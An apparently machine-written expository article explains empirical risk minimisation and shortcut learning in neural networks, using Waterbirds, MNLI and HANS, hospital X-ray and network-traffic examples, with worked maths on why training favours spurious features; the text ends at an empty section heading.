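# Empirical risk minimisation and shortcut learning in neural networks

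## Empirical risk minimisation and what counts as a shortcut

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard procedure for training a neural network on labelled data. It searches the models that the network can represent for the one with the lowest average error on a fixed set of examples. Shortcut learning is a common failure of networks trained this way, in which the network relies on a property that predicts the right answer in the training set but not in some other data. For example, a network may identify an animal in a photograph by the scenery behind it. Developers easily miss the failure because they usually test a network on data from the same collection that they trained it on, where the property still predicts the right answer.

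### The procedure and its guarantee

A network that classifies images is a function f with many adjustable parameters. It takes an input x, here a photograph, and returns a prediction f(x). A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) gives a number that is larger the worse the prediction is, given the correct label y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Developers mostly train with cross-entropy, a smooth loss that is also high when the model gives the right answer with little confidence.

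What developers want is a low loss on examples that nobody has collected yet. Suppose that examples come from a probability distribution P over pairs of inputs and labels. The population risk, or true risk, is the expected loss under P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from P

Nobody can compute this, since nobody knows P. With n training examples, though, anyone can compute the empirical risk:

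R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

ERM chooses the f that makes this average smallest.

Inferring a low R from a low R̂ requires justification. For a single model fixed in advance, the law of large numbers is enough, because the average loss over independent draws approaches the expected loss. But training searches a very large family of models for one that does well on these particular examples, and the model it selects may have done well by chance. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, addresses this problem with a stronger property called uniform convergence, which he describes as a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee. Given enough independent examples from P, the empirical and population risks will, with high probability, be within some small ε of each other for every model in the family at once.

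The case for ERM then takes three steps. Let f̂ be the model that ERM picks and f* the best model in the family. The population risk of f̂ is at most its empirical risk plus ε. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of f*, because ERM picks the model with the lowest empirical risk. The empirical risk of f* is at most its population risk plus ε. So R(f̂) ≤ R(f*) + 2ε, which means that the model ERM picks does nearly as well on new data as any model in the family could.

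Large neural networks strain this argument. A family flexible enough to fit random labels has no useful uniform convergence at realistic values of n. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that another kind of bound, also decades old, covers such networks, because its penalty depends on the individual model and not on the size of the family. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the model compresses to C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ

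R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If a model compresses to 100,000 bits and is trained on a million examples, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most 19 percentage points above its training error rate. With a hundred million examples, this limit falls to 1.9 points. Wilson reports that researchers have obtained informative bounds of this type for models with billions of parameters.

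Both bounds assume that the training examples and the new examples come from the same distribution, P. If the new examples come from a different distribution Q, the risk that matters is the expected loss under Q, which does not appear in either bound. More data from P will not help, because it only tightens the estimate of the risk under P. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) applies this to shortcuts, concluding that ERM uses every correlation in the pooled training data and cannot distinguish those that hold elsewhere from those that do not.

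Developers usually make a held-out test set by splitting their data at random, so it also comes from P. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that such a test shows how well a model performs on the training distribution, but not how it will behave elsewhere.

### Waterbirds, groups and worst-group accuracy

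The most common illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a puffin, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

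The bird's own appearance is the core feature, meaning a property of the input whose relation to the label holds wherever the developers intend the model to work. A gull in a forest is still a waterbird. The background is a shortcut: it predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. A group consists of the examples that share both a label and a shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists their sizes:

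| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The first two are the majority groups, in which the background matches the label, and the other two are the minority groups. A rule based only on the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues placed each kind of bird on land and on water equally often, so the same rule would get exactly half of those images right.

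Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It is reported separately because average accuracy weights each group by its size. A model that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy on data with the training proportions. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM, it reached an average test accuracy of 97.3%, weighted by the training proportions, and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The network classified the training images correctly in every group, including the smallest, so the problem could not be detected from its training accuracy.

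A hypothetical example shows how this misleads a developer. Of 10,000 new photographs, 9,500 show a bird on the matching background and 500 do not. One model classifies the matching photographs with 99% accuracy and the others with 40%, so it gets 9,405 and 200 right, an average accuracy of about 96%. A second model does not use the background and gets 95% of both kinds right. A developer who chooses by average accuracy will prefer the first model. But if both models are then used in a place where half the birds are on a non-matching background, the first model's accuracy drops to 69.5% and the second's stays at 95%. The ERM guarantee still holds, because 96% was a correct forecast for photographs in the original proportions.

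Worst-group accuracy is more informative about such changes. Accuracy on any mix of the same groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy, provided that the examples within each group stay the same. In *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for testing models on changed data, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call a change in the mix a subpopulation shift. They contrast it with domain generalisation, where the model is tested under conditions that were absent from training, such as on images from a new hospital. Researchers also call a part of the data collected under one set of conditions an environment. Classifying a gull photographed in a car park requires domain generalisation, and a good worst-group score on Waterbirds is at best indirect evidence that a model can do it.

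### Shortcuts as decision rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues did much to popularise the term "shortcut learning" with their 2020 paper, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that "perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as real-world use. They call the property a rule relies on a "shortcut feature", but writers often use "shortcut" for both.

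They order decision rules by how much data each one handles correctly. Most conceivable rules do not fit the training set. Some fit the training set but fail on fresh examples from the same distribution, which is overfitting. A smaller set of rules also passes the standard test on such examples, and this set contains both the shortcuts and the rule that the developers intended. Only tests on data that differ systematically from the training data can separate the shortcuts from the intended rule. The ERM guarantee described above protects against overfitting, so it does not rule out shortcuts, which already perform well on fresh examples from the training distribution.

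Their toy example illustrates the ordering. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules pass a standard test on such pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. The network had learned location, and once the researchers broke the link between location and category, it did no better than guessing. Three of the same researchers explain in *Shortcuts*, an article for a wider audience in The Gradient, that location and shape are both valid solutions to the problem as the training data define it, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

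Whether ERM must learn a shortcut depends on the data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, the best possible model for the training distribution must use the shortcut. For example, a surgeon's ink mark around a mole may reflect an examination that the photograph does not show. A model that ignores the mark then has a higher population risk, even with unlimited data from the same source. In the second situation, the core feature is enough to determine the label. A model that uses only the core feature can then score as well as any other on the standard test, but models that use shortcuts can match it, and which model results depends on seemingly arbitrary details of training. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained identically except for the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, could match on the standard test and still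 rely on different shortcuts. Waterbirds looks more like the second situation, since a person can usually tell a puffin from a woodpecker without seeing the background.

### What makes a property a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point with the bird photographs. If the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. No statistic computed from the images alone could show which task was intended.

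Researchers do not agree on the criterion either. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 65 papers on spurious correlations and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it holds on unseen data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it causes social harm. These criteria can classify the same correlation differently. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

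Moonlight is not a shortcut for tides under the definition given for Waterbirds, as long as the relation holds wherever the model will be used. This definition is more practical than the causal one because developers can check whether a feature meets it by collecting data in other places. To apply it, they also have to specify where the model will be used. The background might be a good feature for a camera in one harbour where landbirds never settle on the water.

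A property can also be available as a shortcut even if no model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, first identifies attributes that are correlated with a label, then separately checks which of them the trained model relies on. It counts an attribute a as correlated with a label y when the probability of y given a differs from the overall probability of y. Core features also meet this condition, so someone still has to judge which attributes belong to the task. But the condition rightly includes shortcuts that are far from perfect predictors.

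### The other standard datasets

Three more datasets recur in this research. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, 162,770 of them for training. The usual task is to classify whether the person is blond, and the shortcut is gender. MNLI (also called MultiNLI) consists of sentence pairs. The task is to classify whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are a shortcut to "contradicts". CivilComments contains 448,000 online comments. The task is to classify whether each is toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity such as "Muslim" or "female".

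In CelebA, the shortcut is gender, which is only loosely correlated with hair colour. According to the counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, about 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. This correlation was still enough to lower the worst-group accuracy of the ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained, which was 41.1% against an average of 94.8%. On MNLI, where they used the language model BERT, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% and average accuracy was 82.5%.

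In all four datasets the shortcut is known, meaning that developers can name it before training and sort the examples into groups. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that this sorting often takes domain knowledge and laborious annotation. An unknown shortcut is one nobody has named, perhaps because the pattern is too faint for people to see. Researchers have to infer it from the data or from the model's behaviour.

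## How dataset artifacts arise and lower the training loss

A dataset artifact is a regularity that comes from how people collected or labelled the data rather than from the task. Not every shortcut is an artifact. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so even a representative collection of bird photographs would link the background to the label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations world-induced, and contrasts them with sampling-induced ones, which exist only in the dataset. Its example of a sampling-induced correlation is a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird photographs.

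Artifacts enter a dataset through selection (which things people record), labelling (how they attach the right answers) and acquisition (the equipment and procedures that produce each record). These often act together, as in the hospital case below.

### Selection

People mostly photograph things where they expect to find them, so most pictures of cows show pasture. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) gives an example in which recognition systems handled cows correctly in common settings such as Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on beaches. For a more controlled test, the paper uses images from twenty camera traps, which are cameras left in the field to monitor animals. Models trained on a handful of locations did poorly at new ones, especially at classifying the animals. A new location changes the lighting as well as the background, so this result does not isolate a single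 shortcut.

The selection of training data can create a shortcut even if every label is correct. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) compared the training distribution with an ideal one, in which every label occurs equally often with every value of the shortcut. For example, there would be as many cows on sand as on grass, and as many camels on sand as on grass. They assumed that the two distributions differ only in which inputs occur, so a picture has the same correct label in both. They then studied the most compact summary of the input that keeps all the information about the label. If the training data cover every kind of input, this summary is the same under both distributions and contains no shortcut, but if some kinds are missing, it can contain shortcuts or leave out core features. When the training pictures show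 cows only on grass and camels only on sand, the colour of the ground separates the two labels just as accurately as the shape of the animal.

### Labelling

The best-documented artifacts from labelling are in natural language inference, the task in MNLI. Each example pairs a first sentence, the premise, with a second, the hypothesis, and is labelled "neutral" if it shows neither entailment nor contradiction. Crowd workers for MNLI and an older dataset, SNLI, were given a premise and asked to write one hypothesis for each label, so they invented each sentence to fit a label they already had.

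In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested whether these sentences give the label away. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two MNLI test sets it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%. Without the premises, it should have done little better than guessing, since whether a sentence follows from a premise depends on the premise.

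To find the cues, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

This is positive when the word occurs with the label more often than it would if the two were independent. The top words suggest that workers had a few quick strategies:

- **Entailment:** workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog", or removed exact numbers.
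- **Neutral:** they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective that the premise did not settle.
- **Contradiction:** they added a negation, or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this. Their example paired a premise about two dogs running through a field with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

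The five words most strongly tied to contradiction in MNLI each occur in at most 7.6% of the contradicting hypotheses, so the classifier must have combined many cues. Sentence length is also a cue. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral. The problem extends beyond these two datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

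A hypothesis-only score shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model given both sentences relies on it. As a partial check, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" examples, which fastText had classified correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three full models got 93.4% of the easy SNLI examples right and 72.7% of the hard ones. On one MNLI test set, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. These gaps suggest that the models rely heavily on the cues, although examples without them may also be harder for other reasons.

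McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, provide more direct evidence. They proposed three rules that a model might have learned from MNLI, then built a test set, HANS, in which each rule gives the wrong answer half the time. Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis made only of its words. The subsequence rule requires those words to be adjacent in the premise, and the constituent rule requires them to form a grammatical unit. HANS contains 10,000 template-generated pairs for each rule, each labelled as entailment or non-entailment, so random guessing gets 50%.

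| Rule | Wrong inference under the rule | MNLI training pairs for / against the rule | BERT accuracy where the rule is right | BERT accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

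The same BERT model scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test set. Three other models did about as badly as BERT on HANS, or worse. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but crowd workers were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%), so they were probably not using the rules.

The overlap rule may also come from how workers wrote the hypotheses. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues take this as a sign that workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Only 261 training pairs are counterexamples to the rule, and 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation.

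BERT could probably have learned a better rule. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data, about 8% of its original size, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in every category. Some of this was memorisation of the templates. When they left some sentence types out of the additional data, BERT did well on some of these types and got 0% on others. Still, the experiment does show that the network could represent a better rule, and that training on MNLI alone did little to favour it.

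### Acquisition

Scanners and recording procedures leave traces in data, and a trace becomes a shortcut if it is correlated with the label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied such shortcuts in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems (the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University). Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

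A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on the Indiana images. When the two systems' test images were scored separately, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The pooled AUC was higher because a model can raise it by recognising the hospital. Given the pneumonia rates, nearly three quarters of the pairs that AUC compares in the pooled test set consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right, and it had an AUC of 0.861 without using any information from the lungs.

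A network trained to identify the hospital from the image recognised 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One cue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell inpatient scans from emergency department scans without error. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

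So the hospital predicted pneumonia because of how patients were selected, and it was detectable in the images because of how they were acquired. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the gap between hospitals, the researchers drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each system. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the cases were divided differently between the systems in each sample.

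| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. When the rates were unequal, it did better on images from the training hospitals and seemingly worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

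A recent example comes from the classification of encrypted network traffic, where a model has to identify the application or service that produced a stream of data without reading its content. Each packet of data also carries unencrypted fields, including the addresses of the two machines, port numbers that direct the packet to a program, and a sequence number that marks its place in the connection. Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, found that 87% of the port and protocol combinations in a popular dataset occur with only one application. They trained a convolutional network on the first 600 bytes of each packet, with the machine addresses masked, and it reached 93.6% accuracy. A decision-tree model given only the ports and the sequence number reached 93.3%.

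A traffic classifier that relies on sequence numbers is the counterpart of a hypothesis-only classifier. Sequence numbers carry little information about what an application does, but they usually start from a large arbitrary value. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias in the Shadows* that the leading digits therefore often stay the same throughout a connection and can identify it.

### Why a test set from the same source misses artifacts

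A randomly split test set has the same distribution as the training set, so an artifact predicts the label about equally well in both. Checking the labels does not reveal the artifact, because it is a property of the whole dataset and, as Gururangan and colleagues note, does not make any single example incorrect.

A test can expose an artifact if it breaks the link between the artifact and the label. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, did this for encrypted traffic by changing only how they split the data. A flow is the series of packets in one connection. In the standard split, they assigned flows to the training and test sets at random, so flows from one machine could appear in both sets. In a stricter split, they kept all flows initiated by the same machine in one set. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines two kinds of error for each class and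 averages over the classes; the best score is 100. On a dataset of ordinary and VPN traffic, the leading models YaTC and NetMamba scored 78.3 and 72.6 with the random split, but 23.2 and 23.6 with the stricter one. On a malware dataset, both fell from about 99 to about 75.

Part of the drop could reflect how much machines differ from one another. But in another experiment, Yu and colleagues varied the proportion of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test data. Raising it from none to all increased the accuracy of two models by 32 and 33 points. When the researchers masked the addresses and ports, the gain was only about 8 points, so most of it seems to have come from recognising machines. *ProtoTab* (2026) reports that recent reassessments of traffic classifiers likewise found accuracy more than 20 points lower after controlling for identifying fields and for packets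 shared between training and test data.

A stricter split exposes only the artifacts that differ between its two sides. Zech and colleagues had already kept each patient's images on one side, but the AUC of 0.931 still did not reveal the hospital shortcut, because both hospitals appeared on both sides. Similarly, a partial-input test, such as a hypothesis-only classifier, cannot detect the overlap rule, because that rule depends on both sentences. HANS can detect it, but only because researchers had thought of the rule before they built the dataset. Researchers have since automated some of the search for such artifacts.

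Low accuracy on a partial-input test can also be hard to interpret. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduces an inference dataset in which people wrote the hypotheses to fool a model. Hypothesis-only models do poorly on it, as intended. But in the later, harder rounds, the language model RoBERTa did hardly any better with both sentences than with the hypothesis alone. The researchers attribute this to the test's difficulty, since RoBERTa trained on the same data did well on MNLI.

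### Why the best predictor uses the shortcut

ERM favours using the shortcut when the core feature is noisy, meaning that it sometimes points to the wrong label. The predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution then uses both features.

Suppose that the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A core feature c agrees with the label 75% of the time, and a shortcut s agrees 90% of the time. Given the label, the two are independent, so whether one of them is wrong tells nothing about whether the other is. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the label is +1, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1, are then a sum:

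log-odds = c × ln(0.75 / 0.25) + s × ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 1.10c + 2.20s

The best decision is +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Since 2.20 is larger than 1.10, the sum always has the same sign as the shortcut. The table lists the four possible cases and the share of examples in each, both in training and in a new setting where the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

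| Core feature | Shortcut | Log-odds in favour of the correct label | Share in training | Share in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3.30 | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 1.10 | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Right | Wrong | −1.10 | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | −3.30 | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The decision is correct in the first two rows, so accuracy is 90% in training and 10% in the new setting. A model that used only the core feature would get 75% in both.

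The core feature adds nothing to accuracy here, because a model that used only the shortcut would also get 90%. But networks usually train with cross-entropy, which also depends on confidence. The lowest achievable average loss is 0.56 with the core feature alone, 0.33 with the shortcut alone and 0.28 with both. ERM therefore favours learning both features, even though adding the core feature to the shortcut never changes the predicted label.

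Now suppose that the core feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, giving it log-odds of 2.94. Decisions then follow the core feature, and accuracy is 95% in both settings. But the shortcut still lowers the training loss, from 0.20 to 0.12, by shifting the model's confidence. When the features agree, the log-odds are 5.14 and the model is 99.4% confident. When they disagree, the log-odds are 0.75 and it is 68% confident. These confidence levels match the model's accuracy in training, but in the new setting its decisions are correct in 68% of the cases where the features agree and in 99.4% of the cases where they disagree. Average loss rises to 0.57. A developer who monitored only accuracy would miss this rise, which would matter if, say, a clinic sent only the low-confidence scans to a doctor.

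The log-odds of independent shortcuts also add. A shortcut that agrees with the label 80% of the time has log-odds of 1.39, too little to override a core feature that agrees 95% of the time, which has log-odds of 2.94. Three such shortcuts have a total of 4.16, enough to override the core feature when all three contradict it. The many weak word cues in SNLI may affect predictions in this way.

The X-ray results fit this account. Within a single hospital system, the network's AUC was between 0.73 and 0.81, so the evidence of pneumonia it could learn to find in the images was far from conclusive. The odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high for an image from Mount Sinai as for one from the NIH, a difference of 3.8 in log-odds. When the two systems had equal pneumonia rates, that difference was zero, and the performance gap between them and Indiana disappeared. In MNLI, 89% of the pairs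 to which McCoy and colleagues could apply the overlap rule supported it, close to the 90% in the example.

The example is idealised, since real features are rarely independent given the label and a network only approximates the best predictor. It also doesn't explain why networks often use shortcuts even when the core feature always predicts the label correctly. In that case, the core feature's log-odds would be infinite and the shortcut would add no information.

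### What removing a shortcut costs

In the example with the 75% core feature, removing the shortcut lowers training accuracy from 90% to 75% but raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 75%. With the shortcut, the model correctly classifies every example where the shortcut agrees with the label and misclassifies all the others. Without it, accuracy is 75% in both groups.

If the test set comes from the same source as the training data, a drop in accuracy after removing a feature is weak evidence that the feature belonged to the task. Wang and colleagues found that removing machine addresses and ports lowered accuracy on each of six network traffic datasets, for example from 88.5% to 83.1% for NetMamba on the VPN dataset. Removing other suspect fields sometimes raised accuracy. They argue against always deleting such fields, since an address may be a dependable signal in a factory network that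 never changes.

The effect of removing a feature also depends on whether it is removed during training. When Cherepanov and colleagues masked the ports and sequence numbers only at test time, their neural network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 50.2%. When they masked the same fields in training too, it reached 91.1%. Most of the first drop therefore came from giving the neural network inputs unlike those it had trained on, and other information in the packets could largely replace the missing fields. These results don't show whether that information would remain predictive for traffic from another computer network.

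Removing a shortcut can raise the error even if the core features determine the label exactly. Khani and Liang (2020) proved this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear models with fewer training examples than features. Many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly in this case, and the proof assumes that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

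In their simplest example there are two core features, and the correct output is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The shortcut is s = z₁ + αz₂, for some number α, so it contains no information that the core features lack. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives s = 1 and y = 2. Without the shortcut, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With it, the model can divide the work, with a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, and the sum of squares falls from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

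z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂

The training data contained no information about z₂, so the model without the shortcut ignores it. The model with the shortcut gives z₂ a weight of α, but the correct weight is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, it is closer to 2 than 0 is, so removing the shortcut increases the error. If α is exactly 0 or 4, removal makes no difference, and outside that range removal reduces the error.

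In effect, the shortcut supplies a guess about whatever the training data did not cover, and this guess can be good for some groups and bad for others. Suppose there is a third core feature, also with a correct weight of 2, and the shortcut is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The same training example then leads the model to give z₂ a weight of 2, which is correct, and z₃ a weight of −2, which is worse than ignoring it. Removing the shortcut hurts people who differ mainly in z₂ and helps people who differ mainly in z₃. Khani and Liang also proved that balancing the data, so that the shortcut and the label are independent, does not determine whether removing the shortcut helps or hurts, because that also depends on the core features.

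Similar effects also occurred in neural networks. In one experiment, a small network had to classify whether a celebrity in a CelebA photograph was wearing lipstick, using 1,000 labelled examples. One version of the network also received a flag for whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of examples | Accuracy with the flag | Accuracy without the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
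| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The average fell by only one point, but the smallest group gained 26 points and people wearing both lost 11. The experiment removed the flag but not every trace of the shortcut, because the photographs still showed the earrings. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments, removing identity words changed accuracy most for comments containing the word "gay", where it rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments and fell by 40 on toxic ones. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because whether a remark is toxic can depend on which group it mentions, and some of the labels were biased.

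In a third experiment, with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the shortcut shrank as the number of training examples grew. The theory predicts this, because a model trained on more examples has less left to guess from the shortcut.

Removing one shortcut can increase reliance on another. The CelebA network's accuracy on people wearing only earrings was 37.0% when it received both hair colour and earrings as flags, and 33.3% without the hair colour flag. In the linear theory too, if two shortcuts are positively correlated in the training data, removing one makes the model put more weight on the other.

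Unlabelled data can recover part of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the model with the flag to label 50,000 unlabelled photographs, then trained a model without the flag on these and the original examples. Average accuracy on CelebA rose from 82.5% to 83.2%, compared with 83.5% for the model with the flag, while accuracy on people wearing only earrings stayed at about 59%. The gain on the Wikipedia comments was small.

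## Why training can prefer a shortcut to a feature that predicts perfectly

In tasks such as CelebA and Waterbirds, the core feature should determine the label. A network that used only that feature could get its training loss arbitrarily close to zero and would work equally well in every group. Yet networks trained with ERM have poor worst-group accuracy on both datasets. Shortcuts can add information when the core feature is noisy, but that cannot explain why networks use them in these tasks.

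In Waterbirds, a network could use the background for the majority groups, recognise the remaining images individually by incidental details, and reach a training loss as low as that of a network that uses only the core feature. The network that results depends on the training algorithm, which is usually some form of gradient descent. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For linear models, researchers have proved which solution gradient descent reaches.

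### How gradient descent chooses among perfect fits

A linear model computes an output w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. It predicts the label +1 if the output is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin of an example is its label times the output, so a positive margin means a correct prediction and a larger one means a more confident prediction. With two labels, cross-entropy is

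loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights lowers the loss further, so gradient descent increases the weights without limit. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weight vector.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weight vector approaches that of the max-margin solution, where the smallest margin on the training data is as large as possible for the length of the weight vector. This happens because the loss on a well-classified example is roughly e^(−margin). If two examples have margins of 5 and 10, the loss on the first is about 150 times as large as the loss on the second. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about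 22,000. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins therefore determine almost all of each update.

Equivalently, the max-margin solution has the smallest squared norm (the sum of squared weights) among all weight vectors that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This description makes features easier to compare, because a feature adds little to the squared norm if a small weight on it is enough to produce a margin of 1.

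Convergence is very slow. After t steps, the distance from the max-margin direction is typically proportional to 1/log t, while the loss is proportional to 1/t, so a real training run may stop well short of the limit. The proof covers only linear models, but according to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. They also observed the predicted growth in margins in image classifiers.

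Large margins are usually an advantage. The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses them to explain why gradient descent can find a solution that generalises well among the infinitely many that fit the data. But the standard margin bounds it relies on apply only to new examples from the training distribution, so they do not rule out a solution that relies on a shortcut.

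A preference for large margins does not by itself explain shortcuts. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives an example with only two inputs: a core feature equal to the label, and a shortcut equal to +B or −B. Let c be the weight on the core feature and s the weight on the shortcut. The margin is c + Bs where the shortcut agrees with the label and c − Bs where it disagrees. Any weight on the shortcut reduces one of the two margins, so the max-margin solution sets s to zero. This holds whenever the training set contains exceptions, even if the shortcut agrees with the label in 99% of the examples. A model that relies on the shortcut needs another way to classify the exceptions.

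### Cheap shortcuts and memorised noise

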